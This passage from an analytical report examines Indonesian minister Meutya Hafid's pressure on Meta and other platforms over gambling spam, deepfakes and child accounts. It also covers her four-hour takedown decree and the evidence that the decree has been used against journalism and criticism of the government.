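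She also explained that the spam operators' system watches social media in real time for sudden rises in an account's activity, and bots then post up to thousands of comments there. By her figures, 52% of the spam appeared on the accounts of regional influencers, 31% on those of government agencies, 12% on those of news media, and 5% on those of public figures and politicians. *Minister warns of AI-driven online gambling spam* (2026), the Antara News report of her remarks, has AI in its title, but the automation she described need not involve AI.

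The ministry's usual methods were of limited use against this spam. It can cut off a gambling site or a spammer's account, but it can hardly block a government agency's Instagram page just because strangers have filled the comments with adverts. Hafid therefore needed Meta's help more than she had in March, and her tone was more cooperative. She said that addressing the problem required both the platforms and the government.

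Meta agreed, but Sarim Aziz, its director of public policy for Southeast Asia, cautioned that no single company could solve the problem, according to Antara News' *Indonesia, Meta launch team to combat online gambling spam* (2026). He said the operators altered keywords to avoid automatic detection, and that Meta needed better human moderation as well as better AI.

Moestafa added that the spammers also kept changing the visual patterns in their comments. The headline of Jatmiko (2026), *Meta Akui AI Belum Mampu Redam Spam Judi Online di Facebook*, presented this as an admission that Meta's AI could not yet contain the spam. Moestafa's quoted words were milder. He said the spammers "always adapt", which gave Meta an opportunity to take more preventive action. But the substance is much the same, since the filters were letting a lot of spam through and Meta expected the spammers to keep finding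 ways around them.

Better AI alone may not be enough. In November 2026 Meta employees told The Guardian that the company's AI moderation struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts it should have left alone. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also includes Meta's response that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and find 10% more violations. Those figures are averages, so results in Indonesian could be worse. If the employees are right, pressing Meta to remove more could also lead it to take down more of Indonesians' legitimate posts.

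### The meeting in New York

On 23 September Hafid met Kevin Martin, Meta's global head of public policy, and Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, in New York. By then her main complaint was about children. A 2025 child protection regulation, PP TUNAS, restricts accounts for under-16s, and she wanted a timetable for deactivating their accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta had reported closing 184,000 accounts between March and May, but these belonged to children under 13, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges Meta to accelerate under-16 account deactivation* (2026).

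Hafid also raised gambling, pornography, hate speech and disinformation. She said Meta should do more to find bad content itself instead of relying on the government to cut off access. Meta's count of 27 million restricted items weakens that claim, at least for gambling, though the criticism may be fairer for disinformation.

She also wanted decisive action against content that "violates the law or triggers public unrest". Content that triggers unrest could include lawful posts, such as true reports that make people angry. She warned that platforms could lose access to Indonesia if they broke the rules. In Antara's report, she gave no new compliance rate to show whether Meta had improved since March.

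In October the ministry faulted Meta again, saying Threads had reported no action against underage users more than six months after the child protection rules took effect (Tanamal, 2026, *Indonesia flags Meta's gaps in child safety compliance*).

### The inspection as a way of regulating

The ministry justified the inspection by saying that ordinary contact with Meta had failed. Facebook and WhatsApp each had around 112 million users in Indonesia, by an estimate Khalisha cites, so a slow response to a dangerous medical claim could do a lot of damage. Hafid also cited Article 40 of the ITE Law.

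Some outsiders agreed. Pratama Persadha, who chairs the cyber-security institute CISSReC, argued that corporate interests alone should not determine how algorithms and information flows work. He also saw value in publishing the low compliance rate because doing so made it harder for platforms to treat accountability as optional, according to VOI's *Soal Sidak Meta*. VOI's *Many Platforms Ignore Regulations, Commission I of the DPR Supports Komdigi* reported that Iman Sukri, a member of the parliamentary commission that Hafid used to chair, supported firm sanctions.

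Critics mostly object to the rules Hafid was enforcing. Masgustian, the Universitas Gadjah Mada researcher, told Global Voices that regulating platforms was not a problem in itself, but that the rules had to be clear. "Harmful content for whom?" he asked. A surprise visit pushes a company to obey more demands without making those demands any clearer.

Private pressure can also leave no order for anyone to challenge. Global Voices cites a case from September 2025, when TikTok suspended its live feature during a national demonstration after Komdigi had summoned the company. TikTok called the decision voluntary, and the government denied ordering it. If a platform quietly becomes stricter after a visit from the minister and the intelligence agency, a user whose post disappears may not know who is responsible.

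Hafid may still have been right to confront Meta despite these objections. But the ministry could have made the same complaint by publishing its notices, with personal details removed, along with Meta's reasons for refusing them. Outsiders could then have checked the complaint, and if the ministry was right, Meta would have been just as embarrassed.

### Blocking a tool and pressing a platform

Blocking Grok got faster results than pressing Meta. In autumn 2025 X had not officially responded to a fine by the deadline, but its representatives came to Indonesia within days of the block. The company was evidently more concerned about losing a whole market than about a small fine.

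Hafid's September threat against Meta was less credible than the one she had already carried out against Grok. Indonesians could do without Grok for three weeks fairly easily, since other chatbots existed. Blocking Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would cut off the people she wants to protect, along with many government agencies, and Meta surely knows this. Larger fines might work better than threatening a block. Antara News carried a headline in September about Indonesia finalising fines of up to 6% of global revenue for technology firms. If these apply to takedown demands, the ministry would have an option between a trivial penalty and a nationwide block.

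The two companies also had different tasks. xAI's own product, Grok, made the images, so the company could change what Grok would produce. Meta has to find bad posts among everything its users upload, including posts by people trying to fool its filters.

But acting against a tool only helps when officials know which tool was used. The swindlers behind the Prabowo aid videos could switch to another generator if the ministry blocked the first, and a copier like JS doesn't need one. For this kind of fraud, the platforms that carry the videos are a more useful target, even though progress there is slower and harder to measure.

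## Hoaxes, political speech and the four-hour takedown rule

Hafid's campaign against false information is more contentious than her action against fraud or sexual deepfakes because much of what she calls a hoax concerns the government she belongs to. In March 2026 she signed a decree that gives platforms four hours to remove content her ministry classes as disinformation or hate speech. By November two monitoring groups had traced 94 restrictions on social media posts to requests from her ministry. Many of the posts were critical of the government.

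### Hafid's appeals against hoaxes

On 26 February 2025 Hafid told government press officers to stop waiting until a false story had spread out of control before they answered it. She said they should give people correct information from the start, according to Kemkomdigi's *Menkomdigi* (2025), a press release from her ministry. She cited a survey in which 43% of millennials and Generation Z trusted information from social media more than conventional media.

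Answering early makes sense, since a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the original claim. But Hafid also said that government policy must not lose to hoaxes and "wild narratives", and that press officers should speak with one voice and steer the public conversation. A policy can also lose support because people understand it and dislike it. Press officers who see their job as winning a "narrative war", the phrase in the release's headline, may find that hard to admit.

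In Medan on 13 June 2026, Meutya Hafid asked young people to become ambassadors for a healthier internet, because the government could not protect it alone. She also blamed platforms' algorithms for promoting controversial content, according to Jawa Pos' *Meutya Hafid Minta Generasi Muda Jadi Garda Terdepan Lawan Hoaks* (2026).

Her warning on 3 August, two weeks before Independence Day, was more specific. Wibowo (2026) reported in *Jelang HUT Ke-81 RI, Menkomdigi* that she said people were producing many hoaxes to stir up trouble, and that she described fabricated events, old footage and footage from abroad. Reposting an old video with a new caption doesn't require AI, so better deepfake detection would do little about that kind of hoax.

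When protesters gathered outside parliament on 27 August, Hafid said that criticism was welcome but that she would not tolerate provocation, hate speech or DFK. She advised people to check the source and context of a post before sharing it. Her ministry increased its monitoring of posts and livestreams about the protest, and said that some streamers seemed to be seeking views and paid gifts, according to Infobanknews (2026).

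Alia Yofira, the Purplecode researcher, told Global Voices that the ministry had already asked platforms for data on users who earned money from livestreams, after the August 2025 demonstrations. She pointed out that protesters had used streams to document police brutality and share news of closed roads and first aid. People who expect the ministry to ask for their details may decide not to film.

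### Deepfakes with a political message

In August 2025 a deepfake showed Sri Mulyani, then finance minister, calling teachers a burden on the state. The video caused public anger before officials debunked it, according to the OECD's *Deepfake Video Falsely Portrays Indonesian Finance Minister, Spreads Misinformation*. Mafindo, the anti-hoax group, said the incident proved how easily fake content can turn people against each other. The headlines the OECD collected mention Sri Mulyani's denial and Mafindo's comments, but no response from Hafid or her ministry.

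A year later West Java police arrested three people from Cimahi over a deepfake of Prabowo and threats against him on Threads. The three wanted to make their accounts more popular, according to *Ini Motif Tiga Warga Cimahi Bikin Deepfake AI dan Ancam Prabowo* (Galexia, 2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Manipulated Video of President Prabowo Leads to Arrest in Cimahi* mentions only one man, whom police accused of identity theft and spreading misinformation. Perhaps he made the video and the other two posted the threats. If police were right about the motive, the case was closer to clickbait than to an organised political campaign.

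Also in August 2026, a deepfake showed Yandri Susanto, the minister for villages, announcing that village stalls would close once the government's new village cooperatives opened. Yandri reported 73 accounts to the national police, according to *Mendes Yandri Jadi Korban Deepfake, 73 Akun Dilaporkan ke Bareskrim* (Wicaksana, 2026). Most of those accounts presumably shared the video rather than made it, and some of their owners may have thought it was real.

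Hafid does not seem to have commented publicly on the Cimahi or Yandri videos either. Her four-hour decree was already in force and would have suited both, since each attributed demonstrably false words or images to a real person. Her staff may have used it without announcing it, but the public response came from police and from the officials whose faces appeared in the fakes.

### The Amien Rais video

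Hafid reacted much faster to a video that apparently involved no AI. On 30 April 2026 Amien Rais, a veteran politician and chief adviser of the small Ummat Party, posted an eight-minute video of himself on YouTube. He claimed that Prabowo's relationship with his cabinet secretary, Teddy Indra Wijaya, was more than professional. He also called Teddy unfit for office because he was supposedly gay, and urged Prabowo to replace him with someone "normal".

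Hafid responded the next day, calling the video a hoax, slander and hate speech. She said it was an attempt to degrade the head of state and could divide the nation. She promised legal steps, according to VOI's *Minister of Communication Meutya Tegaskan Tuduhan Amien Rais soal Prabowo Hoaks*. She said anyone who knowingly made or spread the video had broken Articles 27A and 28(2) of the ITE Law, which cover defamation and hatred.

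Her legal argument looks weak. The new Criminal Code had already replaced both articles, and even the old articles did not protect a government from hostility or let a minister complain of defamation on the president's behalf. Teddy may well have had grounds to complain, since Rais's reported remarks included no evidence for what he said about Teddy. But in the statement VOI quoted, Hafid objected to the insult to Prabowo, not to the treatment of Teddy or of gay people.

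YouTube then made the video unavailable in Indonesia, citing a legal complaint from the government. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia’s digital tightrope* (2026) reports that copies circulated on social media and that Google searches for the subject spiked, so the removal may have drawn more attention to the claims. The government's communications agency was gentler than Hafid. According to a headline in Jawa Pos, it regretted that a professor had become the victim of a hoax. It is unclear how Rais replied or whether Hafid took the legal action she had promised.

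Calling the video a hoax also blurred the difference between a fabricated recording and a disputed claim. Fact-checkers can show that Sri Mulyani never said the words in the deepfake, but Rais did say the words in his video. A minister who serves under Prabowo is poorly placed to rule on whether a claim about Prabowo's private life is true.

### What Decree 127 requires

Hafid signed Ministerial Decree 127 on 13 March 2026, nine days after her visit to Meta's office. The decree classes disinformation and hate speech as content that disturbs public order. Platforms that carry users' posts must act on a removal order immediately, within four hours at most, according to Seasia's *Indonesia sets 4-hour deadline for platforms to remove hate speech, disinformation*. In effect, this extended SAMAN's existing four-hour limit for urgent content to a much vaguer category.

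The ministry decides which content the four-hour rule covers. Its stated reasons for the decree include public panic, conflict between ethnic and religious groups, and loss of trust in state institutions. The last is the most worrying, because accurate reporting on corruption or police violence also reduces trust in the institutions responsible.

Mediodecci Lustarini, the ministry official who set out the working criteria, told Hutasoit that a platform has more time than the four hours suggest:

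1. Staff verify a complaint or their own finding.
2. They notify the platform, which has 12 hours to respond about urgent content and 24 hours about anything else.
3. If the matter remains unresolved, the ministry can issue a removal order, and the four hours begin.

By that account, a platform has at least 16 hours in total. SAFEnet, a digital rights group, shares Remotivi's concern that the four-hour limit will make platforms remove too much. The earlier notice partly addresses this concern, but the person who wrote the post has no role in the exchange. Mediodecci also attributed the criteria to "KM 128", apparently a separate decree. If so, a user who looks up Decree 127 won't find the criteria that officials apply.

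*Komdigi Buka Mekanisme Banding bagi Pihak yang Kontennya Dihapus* (Zahdomo, 2026) reports that the decree requires platforms to give users a way to appeal. This should help when a platform made the mistake itself. It is less useful against a ministry order, because a platform that restores the post risks fines under SAMAN and, eventually, an access block.

Published accounts of the decree mention no separate rule for AI-generated content. A deepfake therefore seems to fall under the decree only if officials judge it to be disinformation or hate speech. The Yandri video would easily qualify, but the treatment of an obvious AI parody of a minister would depend on whether the official reviewing it recognized it as parody.

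### The Magdalene case

Writing about the 2024 decree that created SAMAN, the Alliance of Independent Journalists (AJI, 2025) warned that without clear boundaries, officials could class journalism as prohibited content. Officials later did so within weeks of Hafid signing Decree 127.

On 30 March 2026 the feminist news outlet Magdalene posted on Instagram about an acid attack on Andrie Yunus, deputy coordinator of the human rights group KontraS. Military police had announced four suspects, but the post covered an investigation by a group of advocates who alleged that 16 people had taken part. Its first slide showed security camera images of their faces. Meta blocked the post in Indonesia at the ministry's request, which relied on Decree 127, according to *Meta restricted Indonesian news outlet for acid attack coverage* (Dewi and Hermawan, 2026).

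Sabar, Hafid's director general, argued that the post could mislead the public and raise "groundless suspicions that may trigger distrust toward state institutions". He added that the Press Council had not verified Magdalene. But Press Council commissioner Abdul Manan confirmed that the Press Law does not require verification. The council had verified only 1,136 of Indonesia's thousands of outlets by December 2025. Tempo, Kompas and Tirto covered the same investigation, yet the ministry acted only against Magdalene.

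In the statement that Dewi and Hermawan quote, Sabar based his argument on the state's reputation. A better argument would have been that publishing the faces of 16 people as alleged attackers could seriously harm anyone the investigators had wrongly identified. His focus on reputation suggests that the decree's wording about trust in institutions affects which posts officials choose to restrict.

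The authorities lifted the restriction a few days later, after protests from press groups. Public pressure worked for Magdalene, which had the support of dozens of media organisations, but an ordinary user would have far less chance of getting a blocked post restored.

### The ministry's reply

The decree drew a wider backlash only in late October, seven months after Hafid signed it. Commenters on a popular Instagram account complained that the government was quick to silence critics but slow to act on data leaks and online gambling. One asked the ministry to define hate speech instead of issuing a "rubber" rule that officials could stretch. Neither Hafid nor Nezar had answered Jawa Pos's requests for comment when it published Prayoga (2026), *Komdigi Terbitkan SK Takedown Ujaran Kebencian dalam 4 Jam*.

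The ministry replied on 29 October that the rule was not meant to silence anyone and that it protected freedom of opinion, according to Prayoga (2026), in *Dikritik soal Takedown Ujaran Kebencian Maksimal 4 Jam*. Berlian (2026), in *Ramai Disorot, Komdigi Ungkap Kriteria Konten yang Wajib Ditakedown dalam 4 Jam*, reported that Farida Dewi Maharani, its head of public relations, spoke for the ministry. Mediodecci later said that the ministry did not target journalism. The Magdalene case is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless the ministry does not count unverified outlets as journalism.

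Ardi Sutedja, who chairs the Indonesia Cyber Security Forum, also criticised the ministry, asking why such an aggressive tool seemed ineffective against gambling syndicates, which hack government and university websites to plant their links. Prayoga (2026), in *Penindakan Konten Maksimal 4 Jam, Pengamat Soroti Ketimpangan Penanganan Judol*, reports his view that such promotion also counts as disinformation. The criticism is a little unfair, since the ministry has removed millions of gambling items, but a deadline for platforms does nothing about links on hacked university sites.

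### Counting the restrictions

SAFEnet and Remotivi have tried to measure how often critical posts disappear. Their results appear in anoni.net's *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026):

| Restricted or removed items | By 8 September 2026 | By 8 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to ministry requests | 66 | 94 | 28 |
| Attributed to platforms' own rules | 7 | 33 | 26 |
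| Total | 73 | 127 | 54 |

Of the 127 items, 32 criticized the president and another 32 criticized other officials and the government. The ministry's share fell from 90% to 74% only because the platforms' own removals grew faster.

These figures come from people who chose to fill in a complaint form, so they don't measure what share of the ministry's orders concern criticism. SAFEnet believes they capture only a small part of the total, because frightened users may not report. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, it would be far smaller than the number of the ministry's gambling removals. That comparison is only mildly reassuring, since a few well-chosen removals can discourage many other people from posting.

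Mediodecci responded on 13 November by offering to open the ministry's records so that the groups could compare data. She said the system's logs could not be altered. She could not yet identify the 94 cases and said the ministry's own figure might be higher or lower. She accepted that mistakes were possible and promised to correct any the ministry confirmed. Her response was more open than the October statements, but as of 14 November neither the ministry nor the platforms had published their records.

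Critics have also turned to the courts. In September the Constitutional Court ruled that the government must give notice before it cuts off access to content. The ministry is preparing a system for this but had not announced a start date by mid-November. According to EU SEE's *CSO coalition challenges content takedowns under Prabowo*, a coalition that includes SAFEnet and Remotivi has also asked the Supreme Court to review Government Regulation 71 of 2019, which the coalition regards as the basis for the takedowns. Nobody can challenge a ministerial decree directly in the Supreme Court, but challenging the regulation may get around this.

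### The forest-fire posts

In October 2026, as haze from forest fires covered Kalimantan, users complained that platforms were hiding posts about the disaster. CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bantah Pemerintah Minta Platform Hapus Konten Karhutla* (22 October 2026) reported that Hafid denied the government had asked platforms to delete criticism of its response.

The evidence that SAFEnet and Remotivi collected suggests otherwise. Two posts on X that called the president slow to put out the fires received notices citing a request from the ministry. So did a post mourning the animals in a fire at Way Kambas, a national park in Sumatra. The groups say that an Instagram post and a Threads post about the fires also came down at the ministry's request.

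Hafid may have meant that she gave no general order about the fires, while her staff flagged individual posts. Some of the notices may also postdate her denial. But X has no obvious reason to name the ministry falsely, so a blanket denial is hard to believe unless the ministry publishes the orders for these five posts, which it could do quickly.

The ministry was not responsible for every missing post. TikTok applied its own rules in removing a group's investigation of air pollution in Central Kalimantan and a video of a local official planting trees on burnt land, which was unlikely to embarrass the government. SAFEnet also recorded threats from unidentified people who demanded that users delete posts about the fires.

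### Google's closure of YouTube channels

In November 2026 Google reported closing more than 19,000 YouTube channels over a suspected coordinated influence operation linked to Indonesia. The ministry said it would ask Google for an official explanation (Putra, 2026, *Komdigi Minta Klarifikasi Google Usai 19 Ribu Kanal YouTube Ditutup*). The ministry supported action against manipulation in principle, but complained that Google had given too little detail about the accounts, their violations and why it linked the operation to Indonesia.

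The ministry also wanted evidence that outsiders could test, to avoid blaming the wrong people. It said freedom of expression must protect the government's supporters as well as its critics. That remark might suggest that some of the channels supported the government, but it does not establish who ran them. The ministry made these points in a press release, and Putra's report does not quote Hafid.

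The request was reasonable. Closing 19,000 channels could easily catch some innocent users, and a public accusation against people in Indonesia needs evidence. But SAFEnet has asked the ministry for much the same thing. Its *Stop Arbitrary Takedowns* describes an earlier notice to a user about an alleged violation of Indonesian law, which identified neither the unlawful passage nor the legal basis. In October, SAFEnet's executive director asked the ministry to state the legal basis of every restriction and open its review process to the public.
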